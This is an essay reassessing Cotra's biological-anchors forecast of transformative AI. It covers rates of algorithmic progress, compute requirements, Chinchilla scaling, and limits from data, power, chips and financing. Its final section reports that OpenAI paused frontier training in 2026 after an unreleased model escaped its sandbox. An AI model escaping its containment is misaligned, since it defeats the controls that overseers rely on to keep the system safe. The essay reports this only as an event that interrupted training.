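| 12 | 11 | 2031 |
| 15 | 10 | 2030 |

Small differences in the growth rate matter more when growth is slow. Going from 2.5 to 3.6 saves eight years, while going from 12 to 15 saves one. Uncertainty about whether the true rate is 10 or 15 therefore matters much less than it sounds, provided the growth lasts.

Alexander also claims that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to present views. This is true only if one also removes her limit on total algorithmic gains. For the medium-horizon anchor, which has the most weight, she allowed a thousandfold gain over the century. At threefold a year, developers would reach that limit in a little over six years, or by late 2026. They would have passed the hundredfold limit for the short-horizon anchor in 2024.

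The table below shows when a developer could afford 3 × 10^34 FLOP, the median requirement under the medium-horizon anchor, assuming the limit cannot be exceeded.

| Yearly algorithmic progress | Limit on total gain | Training compute after 2025 | Affordable in about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1,000 times | Cotra's path | 2045 |
| 3 | 1,000 times | Cotra's path | 2045 |
| 3 | none | Cotra's path | 2033 |
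| 3 | none | grows fivefold a year | 2030 |

Doubling the rate of progress does not change the date when the limit applies, because algorithms reach the limit before 2045 in both cases. Without the limit, the date moves twelve years earlier, but algorithms must become about a million times as efficient as in 2020. The last row needs a smaller gain of about 40,000 times, but the training run would cost around $350 billion, slightly more than Cotra's maximum of 1% of American GDP.

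The measured gains have not necessarily reached Cotra's limit, because they are for text prediction and test scores, while her limit is on savings for a transformative task. If the savings differ as much as she feared, the limit may still be reasonable. But anyone who uses the threefold rate in her model is assuming that the savings don't differ that much.

### Was the model too sensitive, or too certain?

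Besides complaining about Moore's law, Nostalgebraist made the broader point that a model with many parts could depend on one or two numbers its maker had thought little about. He briefly mentioned algorithmic progress as an example. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* similarly observes that Cotra spent most of her time on how much computation is required and relatively little on prices, algorithms and spending.

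The calculations above largely support his view, though which numbers matter depends on the pace of growth. The medians of the short-horizon and long-horizon anchors are seven orders of magnitude apart. At 2.5-fold growth a year, choosing between them shifts the date by 18 years, so the choice matters as much as any growth rate, but at 12-fold growth it shifts the date by less than seven years. Cotra's focus on the anchors therefore made more sense under her own assumptions than it seems to now.

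Hobbhahn, who objected to the model's fixed rates, wrote in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* that he had collected his disagreements before finding that they led to earlier dates. Fixing a growth rate can rule out early dates. If effective compute starts at 10^23 FLOP and is certain to grow 2.5-fold a year, it cannot reach 10^31 before 2040. If there is instead a one-in-five chance that it grows fivefold a year, there is the same chance of getting there by about 2031. Uncertainty about the rate also makes late dates more likely, but that matters less to someone who has to prepare for early ones.

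Cotra's best-guess curve gave only about an 8% chance that the computation would be affordable by 2030. Alexander thinks a formal analysis with distributions for each rate would have identified algorithmic progress as crucial. It probably would have, but its range for that progress might still have been wrong. Cotra's evidence ran from a halving every 13 months to one every 36, so a distribution based on it would have given threefold progress a very low probability. Hobbhahn had two more years of data when he correctly guessed that progress would be faster.

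Alexander defends Cotra on the grounds that she was nearly right about spending and chip prices and missed badly only on algorithmic progress, which she had openly said was the input she had researched least. A commenter suggested that social pressure had fixed her answer in advance, so she would have adjusted something else if she had used the correct rate for algorithms. Alexander replied that she had little freedom to choose a different rate because there was essentially one study to use. The record of her sources supports him on the rate, but it doesn't settle whether the answer was fixed in advance, because she also used her judgement to set the limits on total algorithmic gains and the weights on the anchors, and either could have moved the date by a decade.

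A critic of Alexander's retrospective objected to the method itself. Rough estimates often work because errors cancel. If you multiply five guesses that are each off by a factor of two in random directions, the product will typically be off by a factor of about five. But an anchor with no real connection to AI could be wrong by any amount, and averaging it with others doesn't help. The critic did not mention that errors in growth rates compound. If an estimate assumes that algorithms improve 1.3-fold a year and they actually improve threefold, it is off by a factor of 2.3 after one year and by more than 200,000 after fifteen.

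The critic also thought Alexander was wrong to say that no new paradigm had appeared. Since 2024, developers have improved models by letting them compute for longer before answering, which adds capability without requiring proportionately more training compute. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities provides some support for this. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Alexander regards the change as real but too small to matter on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude.

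Both could be right, because longer thinking reduces the training compute needed for a given level of performance, which Cotra's framework would count as algorithmic progress. This is another reason to think her assumed rate of progress was too low. But longer thinking also moves part of the cost from training to use. Her model covers only what a developer can afford to train, so it doesn't account for a system that is affordable to build but too expensive to run in large numbers.

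## How much computation transformative AI would need

Faster growth in effective compute brings transformative AI closer only if the computation required is roughly what Cotra estimated, and there is no trend from which to project that requirement. In 2020 she had to guess it by comparison with brains. Developers have since trained models with more than a thousand times GPT-3's computation, and each large run that doesn't produce a transformative system is some evidence about how much computation is needed.

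### The lifetime anchor and real training runs

The lifetime anchor is the easiest to check, because training runs have reached the amounts of computation it involves. Cotra's adjustments raised its raw figure of 10^24 FLOP to a median of 10^28. The last column of the table converts each run's computation into 2020 terms, assuming algorithms improve threefold a year.

| Model | Training FLOP | Multiple of the raw anchor (10^24) | Fraction of the adjusted median (10^28) | FLOP in 2020 terms |
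|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10^23 | 0.3 | 1/33,000 | 3 × 10^23 |
| PaLM (2022) | 2.5 × 10^24 | 2.5 | 1/4,000 | 2 × 10^25 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10^25 | 20 | 1/500 | 5 × 10^26 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10^26 | 500 | 1/20 | 10^29 |

The figure for PaLM, a Google language model, comes from Epoch AI. Those for GPT-4 and Grok 4 are outside estimates.

PaLM's training run passed the raw anchor in 2022, and Grok 4's was 500 times larger than the anchor. Even if the brain performs 10^17 FLOP per second, the top of the range Carlsmith got from counting synapses, the raw anchor would be 10^26 FLOP, and Grok 4's run would still be five times larger. So current methods seem to learn much less efficiently than a growing child.

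Cotra expected this. Her first adjustment, a factor of a thousand, rested partly on Christiano's comparison of technologies with their natural counterparts. The human-made versions tended to cost three to five orders of magnitude more to manufacture, a wider gap than for running them, and she thought a lifetime of learning was more like manufacturing. Adding three to five orders of magnitude to the raw anchor gives 10^27 to 10^29 FLOP, and Grok 4's physical computation is below that range.

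Whether anyone has passed the adjusted anchor therefore depends on how fast algorithms are assumed to have improved. If their efficiency tripled each year, Grok 4's training run is equivalent to about ten times the adjusted median. If the computation needed halved every three and a half years, as Cotra assumed for this anchor, the run is equivalent to only 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, about an eighth of the median.

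There is also more direct evidence against the anchor. Cotra thought that if the anchor was right, it was most likely because a fairly small model, with 10^11 or 10^12 parameters, could become transformative by learning from a signal every one to ten seconds. By her formula, such training would take between 10^23 and 7 × 10^25 FLOP. Developers have since trained many language models of about this size in about this way, some with more computation than that, and the models have been useful but not transformative. A different design might still succeed with the same computation, but companies now have strong reasons to look for one.

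Dropping the lifetime anchor hardly affects the rest of the model. It had 5% of the weight, and sharing that proportionally among the other possibilities would add no more than two percentage points to any of them. Dropping it matters more for the estimated chance of transformative AI by 2036, which came mostly from this anchor and the short-horizon one.

The short-horizon anchor is harder to judge, because Cotra's 2020 rule for discounting totals no longer fits. She gave less weight to totals that companies could easily have afforded, up to four orders of magnitude above AlphaStar's computation. Applied to Grok 4 in 2020 terms, the rule would count against everything up to 10^33 FLOP, including the short-horizon median of 10^31. But a run 10,000 times the size of Grok 4's would cost over a trillion dollars even at Cotra's revised price, so the fact that nobody has tried one is no evidence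 that it would fail.

Comparing models' capabilities with those of animals gives a rougher check of the framework. Cotra wrote that, under her framework, models in 2020 should be much less capable than mice and only somewhat more capable than bees. A mouse brain has about 10^12 synapses, so a model with a trillion parameters is roughly mouse-sized by her measure. Models of about that size now write working software and solve contest mathematics. In 2022 she acknowledged that she had been unsure what the framework implied for the near term, since it amounted to asking how well a mouse would code if it had been bred for coding over millennia. The models' abilities suggest that work done in text and code needs much less computation than a human-sized brain would use. They are weaker evidence about skills that mice have and language models lack, such as learning from a few experiences.

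### Chinchilla and the amount of training data

In Cotra's formula, the amount of training data grows with the number of parameters to the power 0.8. In March 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a better measurement. To learn how best to divide a fixed amount of computation between a bigger network and more text, they trained more than 400 language models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They found that the amount of text should grow in proportion to the number of parameters.

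To test this, they trained a model called Chinchilla using as much computation as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, but with a quarter of the parameters and four times the data. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a wide range of tests. It also beat a model with 530 billion parameters, more than seven times its size.

Nostalgebraist (2022), in *[Link] Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, suggested that this result had implications for Cotra's model, and the commenters disagreed about whether it meant transformative AI would arrive earlier or later. Jacob Hilton, an AI researcher, thought it meant later. If a transformative model has 100,000 times as many parameters as current ones, it needs 10,000 times as much data under Cotra's exponent, but 100,000 times as much under proportional scaling. Training then takes ten times as much computation as under Cotra's exponent, which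 Hilton thought would add a few years.

Cotra's central values give a similar answer. Her formula gives about two training signals per parameter for a network with 3 × 10^14 parameters, while Chinchilla used about twenty tokens per parameter. Using Chinchilla's ratio multiplies the training compute by nine or ten. This adds about two and a half years to the forecast if effective compute grows 2.5-fold a year, but less than a year if it grows 12-fold.

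Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, objected that the result should bring the forecast dates forward, because developers now knew how to reach any given level of performance with less computation. They didn't have to use the new method, so its discovery couldn't increase the amount of computation they needed.

Nostalgebraist agreed with Kokotajlo about the real world and with Hilton about Cotra's model. Her model fixes the number of parameters by assuming that a transformative system uses about as much computation to run as a brain. If a network of that size turns out to need more data, the model's estimate of the computation needed for training goes up, even though a smaller network may now do the same job.

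Kokotajlo's version is the better guide to dates, because the dates depend on what a system can do. There is also a biological reason to think such a system could be smaller than a brain. Animals would need longer lives or faster senses to get more data, so evolution may have made brains larger than they would need to be if experience were easier to get. But larger networks tend to learn more from each new example. If transformative AI has to pick up unfamiliar skills as fast as people do, a small network trained on a vast amount of text may not be a full substitute.

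The net effect is probably small. Hilton replied that the discovery shortens timelines only if it was more progress than already expected, and he doubted that it was several years' worth. Cotra's distribution for the exponent was also broad and gave substantial probability to proportional or even steeper growth. Nostalgebraist concluded that the news mattered less than it first seemed.

Anyone rerunning the model can easily count the Chinchilla result twice. The threefold yearly gain from algorithms is measured at a fixed level of performance, so it already includes the benefit of dividing compute better between model size and training data. Also putting the new exponent into the compute requirement means the same discovery reduces the estimated computation in one part of the calculation and increases it in another.

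### What Cotra changed in 2022

Two years after her report, Cotra moved her median year for transformative AI to about 2040. Three of her main reasons concerned the requirement.

She had at first pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought that automating most of the work in machine learning research and engineering would be enough. If human researchers would need ten years to build an AI scientist, AI assistants that made their field progress ten times as fast would let them finish in about a year, so the arrival of the assistants would be the important threshold. Automating one field should take a smaller model than automating all of them.

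This lowers the requirement by changing the target, and it only works if AI assistants can speed up the field that much. It doesn't depend on any measurement of how hard the original target is.

The next change concerned the ability to learn new skills efficiently, which had been Cotra's main reason for expecting long horizons. She hadn't seen much evidence that this ability was taking less computation to train. When some people pointed to EfficientZero, which learned Atari games from about two hours of play, she replied that it spent those hours learning facts such as that the paddle moves left and right, which a person would pick up in less than a minute. But she no longer thought the ability had to come first. AI research consists largely of writing code, and there is an enormous amount of code to learn from. Most of the reasoning behind a program is also visible in the program, while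 a biology paper leaves out much of the thinking and failed experiments that led to it. Models that learned slowly, from many examples, might therefore automate AI research and then help to build models that learned quickly.

Finally, she added an anchor for "GPT-N", a language model scaled up to roughly the size of a brain. Her short-horizon anchor had assumed one training signal every 32 seconds, but a model that predicts the next word gets about one a second. She allowed for developers also using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and is rewarded for success, as long as it needed far less data than the original training.

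With everything else unchanged, one signal a second would cut the short-horizon median from 10^31 to about 3 × 10^29 FLOP. Grok 4's run was equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP in 2020 terms, so a run three times as large would reach the new median. If effective compute has kept growing at anything like the measured rate, developers reached it in 2026. This is an important test but not a decisive one, because Cotra's distributions are several orders of magnitude wide and passing the median without transformative AI would rule out only about half of the anchor's distribution. The result also depends on the threefold rate, since in physical FLOP Grok 4's run was about 600 times too small to reach the new median.

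### Seconds of training signal, hours of work

Scott Alexander draws a different conclusion about short horizons, based on results from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems and measures the length of tasks they can complete by how long the tasks take a skilled person. He argues in Astral Codex Ten that these results rule out the "seconds" anchor, because AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds and many that take hours, and they still aren't AGI.

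METR's time horizon describes what a finished model can do, while Cotra's effective horizon length describes how a model learns, so it is a mistake to treat them as the same quantity. Her short-horizon anchor is the hypothesis that training mostly on quick feedback may be enough to produce a transformative model, if the model is about as big as a brain. It does not imply that AI becomes transformative once it can do jobs lasting a few seconds.

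One of Cotra's examples shows how far apart the two can be. A simulated creature with many muscles gets a reward only if it walks left for 10,000 time steps. Learning to walk is complicated and takes a great many examples, but the feedback comes within a step. Learning which way to go takes 10,000 steps per example, but there is almost nothing to learn. If one example in 10,000 is of the long kind, the average is:

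(9,999 × 1 + 1 × 10,000) / 10,000 ≈ 2 steps

The creature can then complete a task of 10,000 steps after training with an effective horizon of two.

If anything, METR's results favour short horizons. Language models get most of their training from predicting the next token, yet they can now do tasks that take people hours. This better fits a view Cotra described, that this kind of prediction would account for almost all the training computation because the concepts it teaches carry over to other skills with a little extra practice. When she started her report, she leaned towards the opposite view, that even if only 1% or 10% of the training had to involve tasks lasting months, those tasks would take up most of the computation.

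This evidence is ambiguous, though, because developers also train models on longer problems, where the reward comes only at the end. The effective horizon of a recent model is therefore probably more than a second, but nobody outside the companies can say how much more. Cotra loosely linked the effective horizon to the length of the tasks a model can do when she noted that GPT-3 mostly did tasks that take a person under a minute, which she thought consistent with a short horizon. If the two are linked, the growth in task length from a minute to hours could come from training on longer problems as well as from skills that carry over to longer tasks.

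Alexander also doubts the long-horizon anchor, because most human projects take less than a year or can be split into parts that do. This argument is stronger, since developers can reward a model for finishing each part. But he also claims that all three horizons were off by at least a factor of ten, and here he again compares them with the length of tasks AI has to perform. He cites a guess by the AI Futures team, a forecasting group, that AI needs to handle tasks of a few weeks to a few months before it can seriously improve itself. Even if that were a training horizon, it would be within Cotra's long-horizon range, which runs from about twelve days to 32 years according to Epoch AI's summary.

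### Computation spent at run time

Today's reasoning models use a method similar to a shortcut that Cotra described in 2020, chaining together short steps of reasoning. She added that developers could then train the model to reach the chain's conclusion directly, as DeepMind had done with its game-playing programs AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero. Some of the computation used for reasoning then becomes part of training, so the two are hard to separate cleanly.

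As a made-up example, if letting a model think a hundred times longer improved it as much as ten times the training compute, the training requirement would fall by a factor of ten. That would make the forecast date two and a half years earlier at 2.5-fold annual growth and about one year earlier at 12-fold growth. A shift of that size fits Alexander's view that longer thinking matters little to the date. The true trade-off between thinking time and training compute surely varies by task. Longer thinking should help most where a model can check its own work, as in mathematics and programming, and less where it lacks a fact or skill that more thinking can't supply.

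Cotra could leave the computation for running a model out of her forecast because training required so much more. In her model, a transformative system uses about 3 × 10^23 FLOP per subjective year. The chips for a training run of 3 × 10^34 FLOP, the medium-horizon median, could run copies of the system for a total of about 100 billion subjective years in the time training took. Anyone who could afford to train the model would therefore have an enormous workforce as soon as training finished.

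A smaller training run leaves fewer chips to run the trained model. A network with a trillion parameters that produces five tokens a second needs about 10^13 FLOP per second, a thousandth of Cotra's figure. The chips for a training run of Grok 4's size could give it about 1.6 million subjective years of work in the time the training took. If it needs a hundred times as many tokens for each task, that falls to 16,000 years. This might be plenty to speed up AI research, the lower bar that Cotra adopted in 2022, but it is far too little to make the world economy grow ten times as fast.

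## Data, power, chips and pauses: limits the compute model left out

In Cotra's model, anyone with enough money can buy as much computation as they like, because the supply of chips and power always meets demand. Training data never runs out either. Cotra knew that this was a simplification, and it was fairly safe given the slow growth in spending she expected. But at the growth rates measured since 2020, suppliers have much less time to expand.

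Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, published in 2024, is the most detailed study of these limits. It estimates the largest training run each would allow by 2030. Each estimate is given as an 80% interval, so Epoch AI expected the true value to fall outside the range one time in five.

| Limit | Largest training run by 2030, in FLOP |
|---|---|
| Power at a single campus | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
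| Power across linked sites in the United States | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chip production | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Delays in moving data between chips | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Considering these limits together, Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be feasible, which is 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4. It expected power to run short first, then chips.

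If algorithms also improve threefold a year from 2020 to 2030, a run of that size would be equivalent to about 10^34 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That is roughly two fifths of the median requirement for Cotra's medium-horizon anchor, the one she weighted most heavily. So developers could get close to that requirement by 2030, but the limits would start to matter at about the same time.

### Running out of text

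Language models learn mostly from text written by people, who produce new text much more slowly than training sets have grown. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, compared the growth of training sets with the total stock of public text. They expected that between 2026 and 2032 developers would be training on datasets about as large as the whole stock. Developers could reach that point slightly earlier if they "overtrain", which means training a smaller model on extra text so that it costs less to run.

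The amount of text a run needs follows from a standard approximation:

training FLOP = 6 × parameters × tokens

At the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, training compute in FLOP is about 0.3 × tokens². A run of 10^27 FLOP then needs about 58 trillion tokens and a model with 2.9 trillion parameters, while a run of 10^29 FLOP needs about 580 trillion tokens and 29 trillion parameters. A hundred times the compute takes only ten times the text because the model also grows tenfold.

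Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens after removing duplicates, some thirty times the largest training sets known in 2024 and enough for a training run of 7.5 × 10^28 FLOP. The estimate could be as low as 100 trillion tokens, counting only text that someone has already collected, or as high as 3,000 trillion with private data included. Because training compute grows with the square of the amount of text, the range in FLOP is nearly a thousandfold, from 3 × 10^27 to 3 × 10^30. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year from Grok 4's level, developers would pass the low figure in 2026, the central one in 2028 and the high one around the end of 2030.

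The simplest way around the shortage is to train on the same text more than once. If training on a text four times worked as well as training on four times as much text, it would allow sixteen times the computation. In practice, a model learns less from each further pass because it has already learned much of what the text contains. In Epoch AI's most generous case, developers discard 80% of their data as too low in quality and train on the rest ten times.

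Developers can also train on pictures and video. The internet holds about 10 trillion seconds of video and perhaps as many images. If a second of video or an image carries as much information as 22 tokens of text, they would add about 400 trillion tokens, nearly as much as the web's text. The 22 is a central guess from a range of 2 to 290. It is also unclear how much a model would learn about reasoning from videos, so much of this data may not be the kind developers need.

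### Data that models make themselves

A more promising source is text that AI systems write, because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. A computer can run a program to see whether it passes its tests, or check each step of a calculation. Developers can therefore generate many attempts, throw away the bad ones and train on the rest.

Epoch AI roughly estimated how much computation an existing model would need to write training text for a new one. Suppose the new model is trained with ten times as much computation as the existing one and has about 3.2 times as many parameters. Earlier work by Epoch AI had found that letting a model reason step by step, with ten times the usual computation to run it, improved its output about as much as training it with ten times the computation. So the existing model can write text of the quality needed by using ten times its usual computation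 per token.

Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, and training takes 6. With *P* for the old model's parameters, the costs per token are:

- 10 × 2 × *P* = 20*P* to write it
- 6 × 3.2*P* ≈ 19*P* to train the new model on it

Using only synthetic data therefore roughly doubles the computation needed. If a developer's computation grows fivefold a year, that would cause a delay of about five months, which is small given that it would remove the data limit.

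Epoch AI called the calculation very speculative and left synthetic data out of its forecast. Models trained too heavily on machine-written text can get worse, a problem known as model collapse. An imperfect checker also lets some errors through, so more filtering eventually stops helping.

Reinforcement learning is another way to avoid the need for text, since the model learns from its own attempts. AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way, and DeepMind used about a hundred times as much computation on simulated games as on training the network. Developers need a large supply of problems with checkable answers, which is easy to arrange in mathematics and programming but much harder for work with slow feedback, such as running a company or choosing the next experiment.

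This changes the data limit more than it removes it. Cotra's long horizons already accounted for slow feedback, so a forecaster who adds a separate delay for the lack of feedback data may be counting the same difficulty twice. A shortage of ordinary web text is less of a threat than it looked in 2022. There is no clear sign so far that it has slowed the leading developers, though they publish little about their training data.

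### Power for 10^29 FLOP

Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip in 2024, can do 2 × 10^15 FLOP per second at the low precision that Epoch AI expected developers to adopt. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data during training. If they achieve 40% of that speed, one chip does about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP in 180 days, and a run of 10^29 FLOP needs about 8 million chips. Each H100 needs about 1,700 watts, including cooling and supporting equipment, so the run needs about 14 gigawatts (GW).

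Newer chips do more computation per watt. The table assumes that this efficiency improves by 28% a year from 2024, the trend over the previous fourteen years.

| Chips | Power for a six-month run | Power for a nine-month run |
|---|---|---|
| H100, as in 2024 | 14 GW | 9 GW |
| As efficient as the trend implies for 2026 | 8 GW | 6 GW |
| As efficient as the trend implies for 2030 | 3 GW | 2 GW |

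No single site comes near the figure in the 2026 row. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists New Carlisle, which Amazon built in Indiana for Anthropic, as the largest in November 2026. It has about 1,037 megawatts (MW) for computing equipment, and cooling and other overheads add perhaps 20–40%. New Carlisle had overtaken Colossus 2, Elon Musk's site in Tennessee, which has about 946 MW.

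Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 has the computing power of about 1.1 million H100s. At 40% utilisation, the whole site would take more than three and a half years to do 10^29 FLOP. In six months it could do about 1.4 × 10^28, nearly thirty times as much as Grok 4's training run. Power at a single site therefore leaves room for at least one more very large increase in training compute, if an owner is willing to use the site for nothing else.

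The planned sites are bigger, but not big enough for one of them to do 10^29 FLOP in six to nine months. Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin should have about 2,263 MW by 2028. Meta's Hyperion, with more efficient chips, is due to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028, so it could do 10^29 FLOP in about thirteen months. A shorter run at one site would have to wait for a larger site, which will probably open in late 2028 or 2029.

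### Training across several sites

A developer can spread the chips for one training run across several data centers. In training, the chips process a large batch of text, combine the corrections each has computed, and update the model before starting the next batch. Distant data centers can share a batch as long as they exchange corrections at the end of it. Google trained Gemini Ultra across several data centers.

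Distance between data centers is a mild problem. Epoch AI imagined an 11,000-kilometre fibre-optic loop connecting the main American data centers. Each exchange requires two trips round the loop, which take light 110 milliseconds, so a 300-day run has time for about 240 million exchanges. With batches of 60 million tokens, a guess at what OpenAI used for GPT-4, the run could reach 6 × 10^31 FLOP.

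The capacity of the connection matters more. Sending the corrections for a model with 16 trillion parameters through one of the best network switches of 2024 would take about five seconds each time, which would cap the run at 3 × 10^28 FLOP. But companies can install many switches side by side and lay more fibre for little money compared with the price of the chips. Epoch AI expected connections good enough for at least 3 × 10^29 FLOP by 2030.

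The limit is then a developer's total power. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You reports that OpenAI had 1.9 GW at the end of 2025 and has forecast "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027. If OpenAI reaches that level, it could complete a 10^29 FLOP training run during 2028 by devoting most of its capacity to the run for six months or more. This relies on a company's internal forecast, and the run would keep millions of customers waiting, but it shows that the power available at a single site isn't the real limit.

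### Waiting for the grid

Getting electricity quickly is a bigger problem than paying for it. Epoch AI estimated that paying for all the necessary power stations would add only about 40% to a developer's chip costs in 2030. A gas or solar plant can go up in less than two years, but new transmission lines take about ten. By 2024, new American power plants were waiting an average of five years for permission to connect to the grid, and a transformer could take two years to arrive.

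Developers can avoid part of this by building next to a power station, but then they compete with the station's other customers. When Amazon tried to buy 960 MW instead of 300 MW from a Pennsylvania nuclear plant, two utilities objected that it would avoid paying its share of grid costs. A rich company also cannot simply outbid households, because state commissions oversee what American utilities charge.

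So far these delays have not stopped the trend. In 2024 Epoch AI expected campuses of 1 to 5 GW by 2030, and one had passed 1 GW by 2026. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record power for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The sites planned for 2028 imply slower growth, of just over one doubling in the next year and a half. Some of this difference is because companies have not yet announced everything they will build, so the plans are only weak evidence of a slowdown.

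### Chips and memory

A chip factory prints processors onto discs of silicon called wafers. For AI chips, the manufacturer must then join each processor to stacks of fast memory, known as high-bandwidth memory, in a step called advanced packaging. In 2024, packaging and memory limited production, not wafers. AI chips used only about 5% of the relevant wafer capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all AI chips. TSMC was more than doubling its packaging capacity that year. High-bandwidth memory was almost sold out until 2026, and SK Hynix, the leading maker, expected demand to grow 60% a year.

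From such figures, Epoch AI forecast that the number of AI chips produced would grow by 30–100% a year and that each chip would get 44% faster a year, so total new computing power would grow 1.9- to 2.9-fold annually. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts measured growth in the computing power of chips sold at about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which is within that range. Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, doubled its output in a single quarter of 2026.

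This is a success for the 2024 study, though only two of the six years it covers have passed. A training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP still requires 16 million H100-equivalents for six months, which is most of the 20 million that manufacturers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. If one developer can get about a fifth of the industry's output, the industry has to supply roughly 100 million.

The shortage has also raised prices. You reports that the cost of renting an AI chip for an hour rose about 30% in early 2026. In Cotra's model, the price of computation falls by about a quarter every year, with no allowance for buyers bidding against one another. The long-term decline may continue, since newer chips still offer more computation for the money, but developers who needed extra capacity in 2026 had to pay more for it.

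Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that Anthropic's servers were not keeping up with demand in April 2026, and paying users ran into usage limits and outages. Epoch AI also finds that demand for AI output has been growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. A company short of capacity has to choose between serving its customers and training its next model, a choice that Cotra's model doesn't include.

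### A larger share of the world's chips

The leading companies have grown faster than chip production by taking a larger share of the chips. OpenAI's computing power has roughly quadrupled each year, while the world's total tripled in 2025. According to You's estimates, OpenAI and Anthropic together used only 15–20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. The rest went to other developers and to uses such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see.

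If two companies start with a fifth of the total and keep growing at the same rate, they'll have two fifths after two and a half years and about four fifths after five. If the total grows only 2.5-fold a year, they'll reach four fifths in about three years. After that, they cannot grow faster than chip production. Chip supply should therefore start to hold back the largest developers around 2029 or 2030, and sooner if Google, Meta and xAI expand as quickly.

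Chip supply already limits developers in China. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and Chinese companies are building data centers around domestic chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2. This limit affects who might build transformative AI more than when someone first builds it, since the largest training runs would probably take place outside China anyway.

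The last limit in Epoch AI's 2024 study would apply even with unlimited chips. Data must pass through a model's layers one after another, and each step takes a minimum time, however many chips share the work. Bigger models have more layers and need more batches, so a large enough run can't finish within a year. Epoch AI put this point at 3 × 10^30 FLOP or more, at least fifteen times the run it thought feasible by 2030. This limit could matter for Cotra's larger anchors if algorithmic progress slows and developers have to reach them with raw computation.

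### Who pays

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has estimated that a gigawatt of AI capacity can cost as much as $50 billion. At that price, the 6 GW that Epoch AI thought necessary for a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would cost about $300 billion. The developer could use the equipment for several years, so the run would account for only part of this cost, but someone would have to pay the full amount upfront.

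In 2024 Epoch AI suggested that a model like GPT-5 might persuade investors by bringing in more than $20 billion in its first year. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and by the following February its revenue was running at over $25 billion a year. That figure is a monthly rate scaled up and covers all of OpenAI's products, so it doesn't quite match Epoch's test, but investors did provide money.

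Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces how Anthropic paid for its expansion. In November 2025 the company announced $50 billion of investment in computing infrastructure, more than five times its annual revenue at the time. Lenders have since put up nearly all of that sum. They committed $34.5 billion to a company created to buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom promised to cover most losses on $30 billion of the loan if Anthropic stopped paying. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on most of the guaranteed part but wanted 8.5% on the rest, which is repaid last.

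Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit, but executives from CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda said on a panel reported by The Information that capital is now the main bottleneck. Both may be true, because those three companies rent out computing power and have to borrow heavily to build it, whereas Anthropic had backing from Google and Broadcom. Broadcom's guarantee is also weaker than it looks, because a collapse in demand for AI would reduce its own sales just as lenders asked it to pay.

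The longer-term problem is the size of the whole industry. In You's forecast, investment in AI chips and data centers approaches an annual rate of $1 trillion during 2026, almost 1% of gross world product. Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle were on course to be investing more, together, than their businesses bring in by the third quarter. Once the leading developers are using most of the world's chips, fourfold yearly growth in compute would require total investment to more than double each year, even with better chips. Doubling every year from $1 trillion in 2027 gives $8 trillion in 2030, or about 8% of what the world now produces.

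Nobody will lend that much unless AI is already making the economy grow much faster. In Cotra's model, affordable computation leads to transformative AI, and the growth comes afterwards, but if the computation depends on loans, much of that growth has to come first.

In its 2024 study, Epoch AI argues that society should be willing to pay anyway. If consumption became unlimited once machines did all the work, people with a discount rate of 2% a year would give up 26% of their consumption every year to bring full automation forward from thirty years away to twenty. For the United States, this comes to about $4.7 trillion a year. The calculation shows that the benefits could justify the spending, but not that anyone will have a reason to pay for it, because people who buy an AI company's bonds get 5.75% interest rather than a share of unlimited consumption.

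If investment stopped growing, companies would still spend the same amount on chips each year, and the chips would keep improving. At the measured rates of improvement, about 1.5-fold a year for computation per dollar and threefold for algorithms, effective compute would grow 4.5-fold a year. That is about twice the growth Cotra assumed for the years after 2025, although algorithmic progress would probably slow too if it depends on growing computation. A financial limit around 2028 would therefore bring growth closer to the rate she assumed, but not necessarily down to it.

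### The training pauses of 2026

Cotra set aside the possibility that an outside event would halt AI research, but in 2026 OpenAI twice halted part of its own. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the pause in training for deployment lasted two weeks, and the company delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August.

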